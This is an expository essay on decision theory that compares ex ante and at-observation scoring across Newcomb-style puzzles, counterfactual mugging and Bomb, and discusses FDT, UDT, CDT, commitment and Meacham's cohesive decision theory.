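Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, makes the proof's assumptions explicit. The agent must expect to update her probabilities correctly and then choose the best act. Looking must also leave the situation unchanged. This last condition fails in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it and so uses it up.

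### When free information makes things worse

Newcomb's problem is a counterexample for agents who follow EDT. Skyrms imagines that the experimenter offers the agent a free look inside the opaque box, and that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive this offer. If she looks, EDT will recommend two-boxing whatever she sees, as it does in the transparent version. With a 99% accurate predictor, looking is worth $11,000 to her, while declining and then one-boxing is worth $990,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 to avoid looking. Good's proof doesn't apply because it uses the same P(o) on both sides of the inequality, whereas under EDT the box has a 1% chance of being full if she looks and a 99% chance if she declines and one-boxes.

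A follower of CDT would two-box either way, so the look is worth nothing to her. Skyrms concludes that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general, but *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* disputes this. In one of its cases, an agent can check whether it is raining before choosing between a black box and a white box. If a reliable predictor expected her to check, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. Otherwise, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She is 50% confident that the predictor expected her to check. If she doesn't check, she will take the white box, which is worth $1 to her on average. If she does, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents by her present probabilities.

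The weather is irrelevant here, but by checking it she also learns that she is someone who checked. Skyrms's most general version of the theorem requires her present probability to equal the average of the probabilities she expects to have after checking. Her present probability is 50% and that average is close to 100%, so the theorem doesn't apply. Checking would do no harm if she could commit beforehand to taking the white box.

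Another case from the same essay is harder to dismiss. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence about them. Someone offers the agent a note that names the right box with 90% reliability. If she reads it, she will follow it and can expect 90 cents. If she doesn't, she can expect the dollar, because the psychologist foresaw which box she would take. The average of her later probabilities does match her present ones here. The mistake is in Good's formula for choosing immediately, which values each box at 50 cents and leaves out the connection between her choice and the location of the dollar.

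Free information can also do harm without a predictor. Good assumed that the agent maximizes expected utility, but many people have preferences that violate this assumption. Ahmed and Salow use the best-known example, the Allais paradox. Someone draws a number from 1 to 100. Most people would rather have $5 million if it is from 2 to 11 than $1 million if it is from 1 to 11. But if we add $1 million for numbers from 12 to 100 to both options, most people prefer the second, which is now a certain $1 million. Suppose they can find out before choosing whether the number is above 11. If it is not, both decisions become a choice between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a certain $1 million. They then can't strictly prefer the gamble in one decision and the certain $1 million in the other, so in at least one they have a reason not to find out.

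The observations may also overlap. Ahmed and Salow describe an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. A person who glances at it can only place the hand to within one step, so if it points at 53, she learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. She can pay 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is odd, or the same price for a bet on even. Before looking, she gives each a 50% chance and buys neither. After looking, she thinks even is twice as likely as odd, because two of the three remaining positions are even. She buys the bet on even and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand points, so the glance is certain to cost her 60 cents.

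Some philosophers reply that people can always tell what their evidence is. If so, she could work out the exact position, since only a hand at 53 would have left her with those three possibilities. Ahmed and Salow don't try to settle this, but suggest a safer principle of making your act depend on the answer to a question whenever you can do so for free. For example, she could program a computer to read the clock exactly and bet on odd when the hand is at an odd position and on even otherwise. She would gain 40 cents every time without looking at the clock.

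## Problems where the two scores disagree

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent gets a free look inside the opaque box before she chooses. In this problem and two others, the policy with the best ex ante score sometimes requires an act that the agent can see will leave her worse off.

### Transparent Newcomb

Both boxes are now transparent, and the first always contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the agent to take only the second box on seeing it full, and is empty otherwise. The agent wants only money and knows the rules. The predictor is right 99% of the time, whatever the agent's policy is.

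The predictor has to forecast how the agent would respond to a full second box, not simply whether she will one-box. Otherwise, she could make every prediction wrong by resolving to take both boxes if the second was full and only one if it was empty. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) avoids such contradictions by treating an accurate prediction as a forecast of the agent's policy, not of her act.

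The agent has four policies, because she may see a full or an empty box and can respond to each by taking one box or both.

| If the second box is full | If it is empty | Payoff if the predictor is right | Payoff if the predictor is wrong | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take both | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |
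| Take both | Take one | $0 | $1,001,000 | $10,010 |

The best policy is to take one box if it is full and both if it is empty. This is worth $10 more than one-boxing in the ordinary problem, because an agent who sees that the predictor has made a mistake can collect the $1,000. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020), which simulates populations of agents facing this puzzle, counts it in FDT's favor that FDT agents do better with more information. An FDT agent would pay up to $10 to see inside the box before choosing, while an EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing.

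The at-observation score instead favors always taking both boxes. An agent who sees a full box can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000, and one who sees an empty box can have nothing or $1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 in either case. But this policy is $979,010 worse ex ante than the best policy.

If a thousand agents follow the best policy and another thousand always take both boxes, 990 agents in the first group see the million, compared with only 10 in the second. Among agents who see the million, those who always take both boxes leave with $1,000 more. Among those who see an empty box, the two groups do equally well. The first group is richer overall only because so many more of its members see a full box. The pattern is similar in ordinary Newcomb's problem, except that the agent doesn't know whether the box is full.

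Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if he predicts that she will pay him $1,000 once she arrives. Suppose that he is right 99% of the time and that her life is worth $1,000,000 to her. Agents who would pay receive $989,010 on average (0.99 × $999,000), while those who would refuse receive $10,000 (0.01 × $1,000,000). But an agent who has reached the city is already safe, so paying only makes her $1,000 poorer.

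### Counterfactual mugging

The hitchhiker who pays survives, and the agent who leaves the $1,000 beside a full box still gets a million dollars. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case where the agent who pays gets nothing in return. Omega, an imaginary being who never lies and predicts perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 after tails. Omega tells her that the coin landed tails and asks for the money.

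Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After tails, paying costs $100 and refusing costs nothing.

Unlike in transparent Newcomb, the agent's policy affects only what she receives, not what she is likely to see. The scores can disagree even if Omega is imperfect. If Omega is right with probability r about both agents who pay and agents who refuse, paying has the better ex ante score whenever r exceeds 0.505.

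Nesov rules out the usual practical reasons for paying. The agent hears of the game only after the toss, so she could not have signed a contract beforehand to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused. She will never meet Omega again, so she has no reputation to protect. Some physicists believe that every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, so she might hope that her payment enriches a copy of herself. Nesov therefore stipulates that this coin lands tails in almost every branch. The only benefit of being someone who pays is the $10,000 she would have received if the coin had landed heads.

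### Bomb

MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a case in which following the best policy means a painful death. The agent, who is the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor put a bomb in Left if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted Left. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) predictions, and the agent will never face another predictor. The agent can see a bomb in Left, along with a note in which the predictor explains that she predicted Right. If the agent takes Left, she will burn slowly to death.

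To calculate the ex ante scores, assume that the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing the bomb and the note, that both kinds of forecast have the same error rate, and that an agent who finds Left empty takes it for free. Let burning to death be as bad for her as losing B dollars. If she would take Left despite the bomb, she burns in one case in 10²⁴, so her expected loss is B/10²⁴. If she would take Right, she pays $100 in every case but one in 10²⁴, so her expected loss is almost exactly $100.

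Taking Left therefore has the better ex ante score unless burning is worse than losing about 10²⁶ dollars. If burning were as bad as losing a trillion dollars, the policy of taking Left would lose her a trillionth of a dollar on average. But once she sees the bomb, she loses B by taking Left and $100 by taking Right, so Right has the better at-observation score for anyone who would pay $100 not to burn to death.

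A commenter on MacAskill's essay objected that people react strongly to tiny chances of terrible outcomes, whatever decision theory they accept. Most of us wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had one chance in 10²⁴ of burning us to death. The commenter suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less accurate. If she is right 99% of the time, people who would take Left lose $10 on average and people who would take Right lose $99. These are also the average losses from refusing and from paying the blackmailer who threatens to publish an embarrassing secret. Bomb is the same problem with a much more accurate predictor and a much worse penalty.

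### What the predictor's simulation saw

MacAskill says that the predictor simulated the agent, but he doesn't say what the simulated agent saw. Another commenter pointed out that this detail can change what the agent should do. Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would have taken it, since it was free and harmless, so an accurate predictor would have predicted Left. A real agent who finds a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake. Her response to the bomb had no influence on the prediction, so both scores recommend paying $100 for Right.

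The scores disagree only if the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb. The same condition made transparent Newcomb consistent, and without it Bomb can also be inconsistent. An agent could resolve to do the opposite of whatever the note predicted, and a predictor who always left a truthful note would then always be wrong.

Commenters on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) analyzed a version of the bomb problem in which the predictor sometimes leaves a note that is sometimes truthful. To keep the error rate at one in 10²⁴ for every possible agent, truthful notes would have to be at least that rare. An agent planning ahead would then normally take Left if there was no note and Right if a note warned of a bomb. MacAskill's objection to FDT therefore depends on the version where the simulated agent saw the bomb. Defenders of FDT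 usually accept that it recommends Left in that case.

### Why choosing a policy after looking is not enough

An agent who compares whole policies after she has seen the boxes does not get the ex ante answer. Once she treats the full box as given, the policy of leaving the $1,000 is worth $1,000,000 and the policy of taking both boxes is worth $1,001,000, so she takes both, just as she would if she compared single acts.

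The agent's comparison leaves out the chance of seeing a full box, which is 0.99 under one policy and 0.01 under the other. In counterfactual mugging, it leaves out everything that could happen after heads. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that an agent who wants to act as she would have committed herself to act must evaluate policies instead of acts and stop conditioning on what she has observed.

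In a symmetric version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands. It then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had the coin landed the other way.

| Policy | Result after heads | Result after tails | Ex ante score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only after heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only after tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
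| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she waits for the coin and it lands tails, her best policy is to pay only after heads, so she refuses. If it lands heads, her best policy is to pay only after tails, so she also refuses. She follows the policy that looks best at the time and gets nothing either way. Someone who chose a policy before the toss and kept to it would get $9,900 however the coin landed.

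Ignoring the observation while still comparing single acts doesn't work either. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has now tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that judging her choice by her prior would absurdly mean ordering avocado. Abram Demski replied that a policy can depend on what she learns. If her prior gave avocado a 60% chance of being her favorite, then under that prior, always ordering avocado would get her the sandwich she prefers 60% of the time, while ordering whichever she turned out to prefer would get it every time. The second policy therefore scores higher under her prior, and following it means ordering hummus now.

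Yudkowsky and Soares's FDT reaches the ex ante answer in a slightly different way. Their agent uses the observation to identify which of her possible responses she is choosing, but she doesn't treat the box's contents as fixed. When she imagines taking both boxes, the second box is probably empty. If q is the chance that she would take both boxes on seeing the second one empty, one-boxing scores 990,000 + 10q dollars and two-boxing scores 10,010 + 990q. One-boxing therefore scores at least $979,010 more, whatever q is.

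The disagreement between the two scores is separate from the dispute between causal and evidential theories. MacDermott and colleagues describe versions of CDT and EDT that choose policies without conditioning on the observation, and both versions take one box when it is full. They also describe a version of FDT that conditions on the observation and takes both boxes.

### The case for judging from before the observation

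Supporters of the ex ante score can point out that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves want to commit, before the predictor makes her forecast, to leaving the $1,000 when the other box is full. This commitment would raise an agent's expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,010, so she would pay up to $979,010 for the chance to make it. MacDermott and colleagues note that an agent who simply acts as she would have committed to act gets the same result without needing that chance. Critics of CDT and EDT argue that a theory's advice is flawed if its followers would pay that much to avoid following it.

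This argument is especially useful when agents can't prepare. Omega gives no warning before tossing the coin, so an agent who would pay only if bound by a contract misses the $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads. Over many unrelated muggings of this kind, agents who pay gain an average of $4,950 per toss.

In his reply to MacAskill, Demski uses the same standard to defend taking Left in Bomb, arguing that the choice is optimal according to the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill starts his story when the bomb is already in front of the agent, but he also says that the predictor almost never makes mistakes. Demski thinks that if we are told about the other outcomes and their chances, we are entitled to count them. Someone who took Left would almost certainly have found it empty and saved $100.

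On this view, complaining about the one case in 10²⁴ is like criticizing a good bet because it lost, or calling airline passengers foolish because their plane crashed. However, the gambler and the passengers can do nothing about their bad luck by the time they discover it, while the agent in Bomb can still take the safe box. The comparison supports her original plan, but it doesn't show that she should carry it out once she can see that it has failed.

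Demski could reply that the plan was available only to someone who would carry it out, since the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen a change of mind. But this reply leads back to the dispute over whether a good disposition makes an act rational.

### Guaranteed Payoffs

MacAskill's main argument for the at-observation score is a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each of her acts would bring her, she should choose the act with the highest utility. She doesn't need expected utility, because she has no uncertainty to average over. MacAskill considers the principle one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory. The policies that win ex ante violate it in all three puzzles, since an agent who follows them gives up $1,000 in one, gives away $100 in another and burns to death in the third.

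A careful reasoner may never be completely certain of anything, but MacAskill thinks a similar principle would cover near-certainty. Demski objects for a different reason. If there were no predictor, and the agent simply found one box with a bomb and another that cost $100, Demski would agree that she should pay. CDT and EDT treat Bomb as the same choice, because the predictor doesn't affect what will now happen if she takes either box, while UDT treats it as different, because her response to the bomb affected how likely she was to find one.

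The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, makes a similar argument about a blackmailer who demands a single $1 payment to keep a ruinous secret. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz asks how this is relevant to someone already being blackmailed, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." Followers of CDT do far better than followers of FDT in that situation, and $1,000 better when they see a million in the transparent box.

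Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He prefers to ask which theory gets better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them. He admits he can't prove his test is better. His test relies on the at-observation score, just as Demski's relies on the ex ante score, so neither gives supporters of the other score a reason to switch.

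The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives another example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor will wake you only if he predicts that, thirty years later, you will painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. His predictions are 99.9% accurate. Suppose that waking up is worth $1,000,000 to you and keeping your leg is worth $300,000. People who would cut off their leg average 0.999 × $700,000 = $699,300, and people who would not average $1,000. Yet once the thirty years have passed, you are certainly awake whether or not you cut off your leg, so cutting it off only loses you $300,000.

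Cutting off the leg, which Bentham's Bulldog finds crazy, is like paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, apart from the size of the loss and the thirty-year delay. Following Guaranteed Payoffs means keeping your leg but also refusing to pay the driver who saved your life, while maximizing the ex ante score means paying him but also cutting off the leg. Anyone who wants to pay the driver and keep the leg needs a further principle to separate the two cases, such as a duty of gratitude or a limit on how much you must sacrifice to follow a plan.

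### Whether the agent might be the simulation

Some defenders of FDT deny that the agent in these puzzles is certain of her situation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues that if the predictor works by simulating her, the simulated agent must see what the real one sees. She therefore can't tell which of them she is. If she is the simulation, taking Left won't burn her to death, and it will cause the predictor to leave Left empty for the real agent.

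The essay compares counterfactual mugging to a puzzle about two identical white rooms. Omega tosses a coin, puts you to sleep in one of the rooms depending on how it lands, and gives you a pill that makes you forget what happened before. When you wake up, you can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. You have no idea how the coin landed, so the box is worth $4,950 on average and you should take it. In counterfactual mugging, if the coin lands heads, Omega has to simulate telling you that it landed tails. According to the essay, being told "tails" therefore leaves a 50% chance that the coin really landed heads, so you should pay.

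This argument depends on how the predictor works. A commenter asked what would happen if the predictor in Bomb studied the agent's brain without simulating her. FDT would still seem to recommend Left, but the agent would have no reason to think she might be a simulation. Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar point by stipulating that the simulation isn't conscious. An agent who knows she is conscious then knows the bomb is real.

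The argument also depends on whom the agent cares about. Bentham's Bulldog objects that a selfish simulation would not care about saving the real agent $100. If she is the simulation, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, taking Left will kill her, so she should take Right. UDT avoids this result by assigning utility to whole histories of the world without marking any person as "me", so the simulated agent cares about what happens to the real one. That may be a sensible way to design an AI, but many people seem to care about themselves in particular.

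Before opening her eyes and seeing the bomb, even a selfish agent might want to commit to taking Left. But if she had made no such commitment, she could still say that Right was best for her now. The simulation argument can make the two scores agree when she might be a simulation and cares about the real agent, but it doesn't help her choose between the scores when she knows she is real.

### Keeping a commitment to one's past self

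Under the 2026 proposal for a separate "commitment theory", the agent knows the bomb is real and that taking Left will do her no good, but she should take Left anyway, out of loyalty to her past self. We could make a single general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to, instead of a new one for each puzzle. Someone who had made this commitment would pay Omega after tails to keep her word, even if she had never heard of the game when she made it.

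People bind themselves this way to some extent. If you tell yourself in the evening to get up early, you may get up even though you no longer want to. Whether anyone could keep such a commitment when facing a live bomb is a question for psychology. An agent who couldn't keep it would gain nothing from making it, because an accurate predictor would know she was going to break it.

The agent might also value keeping her word. Suppose not betraying her past self is worth $150 to her. Paying Omega $100 would then leave her $50 better off even after tails, so paying would rank higher on both scores. Schwarz suggests something similar about blackmail. A proud or vengeful follower of CDT may prefer exposure to giving in, so blackmailers will leave her alone. If exposure would cost her $1,000 and silence costs $100, her pride must be worth more than $900 to her for her to refuse.

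However, the more she loses by acting loyally, the more she has to value loyalty. A sense of honor worth $150 is enough to make someone pay Omega, but not to make anyone take the bomb. Unless she values loyalty enough to outweigh the bomb, taking Left is still the worse option by her own preferences when she sees it. The proposal can explain why she might take Left, but critics can still deny that it is the rational choice.

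The commitment is also harder to justify if the agent never made it. An agent who decides to one-box in the ordinary Newcomb's problem usually discovers that she was a one-boxer all along and that the box is full, whereas an agent who pays in counterfactual mugging just loses $100. She may agree that she should pay in all future muggings and still ask why she should pay in this one.

Demski answers that we should reason about the present case as we do about future ones. When the agent thinks about how to make decisions in general, she prefers methods that would have her pay, and she hasn't adopted a method if she rejects it whenever she faces a real mugging. But this assumes that she did her thinking before she learned how the coin had landed. If she first considers the question after the coin lands tails, she doesn't want to pay, though a minute before the toss she would have wanted her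 later self to.

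## How early the earlier standpoint should be

"Ex ante" only means "before the event", so an ex ante score is incomplete until the evaluator says which event. For example, the agent in counterfactual mugging wants her later self to pay when she considers the question a minute before the coin toss, but she may want her later self to refuse when she considers it a week earlier, before she has heard how Omega decides whom to reward.

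### An example with two possible rules

Suppose Omega follows one of two rules, which the agent thinks are equally likely. Omega will tell her which rule holds before it tosses the coin. Under the first rule, which is the usual game, Omega asks her for $100 after tails, and after heads it pays her $10,000 if she would have paid after tails. Under the second rule, Omega never asks for anything, and after heads it pays her $10,000 if she would have refused to pay on hearing that the first rule held and the coin had landed tails.

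Before she learns which rule holds, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 under the first rule and nothing under the second, so it scores $2,475. Refusing is worth nothing under the first rule and $5,000 under the second, so it scores $2,500. Once she knows that the first rule holds, paying scores $4,950 and refusing scores nothing.

| What the agent knows | Paying | Refusing | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
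| Neither the rule nor the coin | $2,475 | $2,500 | Refuse |
| The first rule holds | $4,950 | $0 | Pay |
| The coin landed tails | −$50 | $0 | Refuse |
| The first rule holds and the coin landed tails | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |

The third row would apply if Omega told her the result of the toss before the rule. Since she could learn the two facts in either order, the possible standpoints don't have a single order from early to late. She may never have occupied some of them. In the original puzzle, she hears of the game only after the toss, so she never knew the rule without also knowing the result.

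People who want her to pay score her from the standpoint in the second row, but it is hard to justify not going back to an earlier one. They tell her to count the $10,000 she would have received after heads, even though she knows the coin landed tails. By the same reasoning, she should count the $5,000 she could have expected under the second rule, even though she knows the first one holds. She can't influence the coin or the rule, and in both cases Omega would have rewarded her for what she does now.

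The verdict in the top row also depends on her exact beliefs. If she gives the first rule probability p, paying scores 4,950p and refusing scores 5,000(1 − p), so paying wins when p is above about 0.5025. Raising her confidence in the first rule from 50% to 51% reverses the verdict. Abram Demski's standard is to judge agents on the whole process that puts them into a problem, but the evaluator still has to decide whether that process starts with the coin or with the choice of rule.

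### Plans and resolutions

David Gauthier proposed that if following a plan maximizes an agent's expected utility at some time, the agent should later perform the acts the plan includes. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, traces this to an argument about intentions. An agent can benefit from intending an act that it would not benefit from performing, such as retaliating against an attacker. Gauthier held that the intention is then rational, and that if the intention is rational, so is acting on it.

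Greene points out that Gauthier's proposal doesn't specify when to evaluate the plan. In Newcomb's problem, the best plan is to one-box if evaluated the day before the prediction, but to two-box if evaluated the day after. If any time before the choice is allowed, the proposal recommends both.

"Before the prediction" is also imprecise, because there may be more than one prediction. Suppose an even earlier predictor, also 99% accurate, paid $10,000,000 into the agent's bank account if he expected her to take both boxes. Before either prediction, a two-boxing plan is worth $9,911,000 and a one-boxing plan $1,090,000. Between the two predictions, one-boxing is worth $979,000 more. After both, two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. The calculation includes everything that depends on her plan only when it is made from the earliest standpoint, which is the main reason for going back as far as possible.

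According to Greene, Gauthier later retreated to the weaker view that an agent should follow a plan only if acting on it leaves her better off than if she had never committed to it. On this view, she would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, who would otherwise have left her in the desert, but she would not pay Omega after tails.

Greene notes that the weaker view does badly against threats. If the blackmailer with the embarrassing secret writes to someone who had planned to refuse, sticking to her plan costs her $1,000, while she would have lost only $100 without the plan. On this view she should therefore pay, and since he can foresee this, she does no better on average than people who never planned to refuse.

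Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" notices that a plan maximizes expected utility, resolves to follow it, and later acts on the resolution. The earlier standpoint is then the time of the resolution, which gives the evaluator a definite date and a set of beliefs that the agent actually held. But an agent who isn't told of a prediction in advance has no chance to make a resolution, and McClennen's theory then recommends the same choice as CDT. Greene observes that agents in Newcomb's problem usually learn of the prediction only when they are offered the boxes, so a resolute chooser takes both.

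Chance can also determine when someone makes a resolution. In the example with two rules, someone who made up her mind before hearing the rule would refuse to pay, and someone who first thought about it just afterwards would pay, even though the two may have the same evidence and goals by the time Omega asks for the money.

### Meacham's initial credences

A theory can avoid this by asking what the agent would have committed herself to, whether or not she ever did. The philosopher Christopher Meacham's "cohesive decision theory" does so by going back to her initial credences, meaning her first degrees of belief. It evaluates "comprehensive strategies", each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face. Write ic for her initial credences, CS for a comprehensive strategy, and u(wᵢ) for the utility of a possible world wᵢ. The strategy's score is

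CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(wᵢ : CS) × u(wᵢ)

Meacham leaves open whether the colon stands for a causal or an evidential connection between the strategy and the world. The agent performs the act that the highest-scoring strategy assigns to her present problem.

She may not remember her initial credences, so Meacham gives a second version that averages over what they might have been. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that she started out 60% confident in Omega's first rule, and 40% likely that she started out 30% confident. Her average initial confidence is 48%, below the 50.25% threshold, so she refuses to pay.

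Meacham suggests that we might treat the initial credences as "ur-priors", the beliefs an agent would have before any evidence. Greene objects that these give the wrong results. The theory recommends smoking in the smoking lesion only if we read the colon causally. In Newcomb's problem, a causal reading favors one-boxing if the prediction is still to come and two-boxing if it has already happened. An agent without any evidence doesn't know today's date, so she has to assign a probability to each possibility.

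Let p be her initial probability that the prediction lies ahead, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. If it does lie ahead, a one-boxing strategy gains $999,000. If it doesn't, one-boxing loses $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better when

999,000p > 1,000(1 − p)

which means that p must be above 0.001. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the threshold is about 0.00102.

Whether p reaches one in a thousand depends on details that shouldn't matter. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be at any day of an 80-year life, which has about 29,220 days. She should one-box if the prediction came when she was 40 days old (p is about 0.0014), but two-box if it came when she was 20 days old (p is about 0.0007). With $500,000 in the transparent box instead of $1,000, she should one-box only if the prediction came after her fortieth birthday. Agents whose theory recommends one-boxing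 get more money on average in all these cases, as long as they could have adopted the theory before the prediction. Greene also doubts that an agent with no evidence could have definite beliefs about the date.

Greene's own experiment starts when the agent could first adopt a decision theory. She doesn't need to have made a resolution, as McClennen's standpoint requires, or to forget the date, as Meacham's does. But this starting point creates a sharp boundary. If she could first adopt a theory on her eighteenth birthday, she should one-box against a predictor who examined her the next day and two-box against one who examined her the day before, even if the two are equally accurate. Greene accepts this boundary. He suggests FDT might avoid the difficulties with Meacham's theory, since it is based on what follows from the output of her decision function and doesn't refer to causes or dates.

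### Why the date matters more for causal scores

Once the predictor has filled the box, CDT treats its contents as fixed. The causal score of one-boxing therefore falls at the moment of prediction, even if the agent learns nothing new.

Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, give the example of a predictor who studies the agent's DNA at birth. From any standpoint after her birth, CDT recommends two-boxing. They therefore measure ex ante performance evidentially, by the expected utility given that the agent has a certain policy. A one-boxing policy is equally strong evidence of a full box before and after the prediction.

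| Standpoint | Causal advantage of one-boxing | Evidential advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction | $979,000 | $979,000 |
| After the prediction, contents unknown | −$1,000 | $979,000 |
| After she learns the contents | −$1,000 | −$1,000 |

The evidential score still depends on what the agent knows, so it doesn't help with Omega's two rules, where both kinds of score change in the same way. The agent's knowledge of herself can matter too. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (Bensinger, 2021), Demski argues that EDT will eventually learn to two-box if the predictor is no better than the agent at forecasting her choice. If she already knows what she is going to do, doing it tells her nothing more about the box. An evaluator who wants the $979,000 advantage then has to use a standpoint from before she knew herself so well.

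Demski makes a related point about voting. An agent can estimate how many other people's votes go with hers from how strongly their decisions are correlated with her own. That correlation would usually be much stronger if she forgot some of what she knows. Someone using an evidential score can therefore ignore the date but still has to decide what the agent should forget. The smoking lesion also remains a problem for evidential scores.

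Cooper and colleagues explore a way for CDT to get similar results without using an earlier standpoint. If the predictor works by simulating the agent, and she thinks it 50% likely that she is the simulation, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing the box to be full. By CDT's calculation, one-boxing is then worth 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500 more than two-boxing. They suggest that she might treat the prediction as something that may be happening now even if the predictor doesn't literally simulate her.

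### The agent that CDT would choose to become

A follower of CDT who could permanently rewrite her own decision procedure would often want to. Suppose she gets the chance on March 1. If a predictor examines her on March 2, he will examine the new procedure, so a procedure that one-boxes will cause him to fill the box 99% of the time. If he examined her on February 28, her new procedure can't affect what is in the box, and one-boxing would lose her $1,000. She will therefore write a procedure that one-boxes against predictors who examine her after the change and two-boxes against those who examined her before it. Some writers call the result "son of CDT".

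The successor averages $990,000 against the March predictor and $11,000 against the February one, although the two are equally accurate and offer the same boxes. The difference depends on when the predictor examined her rather than when he made his forecast. She would still two-box against a predictor who made his forecast in March from a brain scan taken in February, because the scan shows her old procedure. If she won't know when he examined her, Greene's threshold applies again, and she one-boxes if there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it was after the change.

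The successor also keeps using the beliefs she had on March 1. If Omega later forecasts her behavior and tosses a coin, she will pay after tails. If she already knew on March 1 that the coin had landed tails, she will refuse. If she knew about Omega's two rules but not which one held, she will refuse even after learning that the first rule held.

Critics of CDT find the cut-off arbitrary. If the prediction was made after March 1, she gives up $1,000 for reasons that don't count under CDT at the moment of choice, so they ask why she shouldn't do the same for earlier predictions. A defender can answer that the cut-off separates the predictions her rewriting can influence from those it can't, which is the distinction that matters under CDT. An evaluator can't give "CDT with the power to change itself" an ex ante score without knowing when the change takes place. Someone who rewrote herself at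 20 will one-box in some cases where she would have two-boxed if she had waited until 40.

### What an early prior costs

The further back the evaluator goes, the more predictions the agent's policy can influence, but the less she knows when she chooses that policy. In the published exchange, Demski told the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that UDT's basic problem is which prior to use and how much information to leave out. Demski also wondered whether real agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent belief states.

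Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* avoids dates by making the prior part of the agent's design. The designer gives an AI a list of programs that might describe the world, with a probability for each, and the AI never revises these probabilities. It can ignore a program only if the program never gives it the present input and doesn't depend on its answer. Suppose the designer gives Omega's two rules equal weight. Under the second rule, nobody ever tells the AI that the first rule holds, but Omega still rewards it for what it would do if told. The AI therefore can't ignore the second rule and refuses to pay.

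A commenter on Dai's post suggests a simpler instruction: the AI should do whatever its creator would have wanted if the creator had had time to write down the best response to every possible input. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory. It makes the AI pay in ordinary counterfactual mugging, because paying maximized the creator's expected utility when the creator wrote the code. It also fixes a moment and a set of beliefs, though they are the creator's.

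A fixed prior doesn't stop an agent from learning. Dai describes an AI that predicts the colors of balls drawn one at a time from an urn with five red balls and five white ones. The algorithm with the best average score gives the first ball a 1/2 chance of being red and, if it is red, gives the second a 4/9 chance, just as an agent who updated on each draw would.

Choosing from an earlier standpoint can leave an agent worse off when an outcome she has since ruled out would have depended on what she does now. For example, many agents might each meet Omega once, initially thinking its two rules equally likely. If Omega always follows the first rule, agents who choose their policy before learning the rule get nothing, while those who choose just afterwards average $4,950. If Omega uses each rule half the time, the agents who choose earlier come out ahead by only $25 on average. The advantage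 can be much larger, reaching $4,005 when agents correctly think the second rule 90% likely. The gain or loss from choosing early depends on how accurate the agents' initial beliefs were, and learning the true rule afterwards does not correct a mistake in them.

Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, agrees that an agent who only wants to maximize expected value according to a given prior should be updateless. But Soto thinks updateless agents will probably do worse on average, partly because of "trapped priors", early beliefs that no later evidence can change, and partly because they may fail to coordinate.

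Bargaining shows how this could happen. Suppose two agents can share $100 if their demands total no more than that. Each initially thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will back down, so committing to demand $70 has an expected value of $56, more than the $50 from an even split. If both commit, they get nothing. Each would do better to accept $30 after learning of the other's commitment, but each has decided in advance to ignore that information. Soto has seen no convincing argument that most superintelligent AIs would arrive at beliefs that let them avoid such failures.

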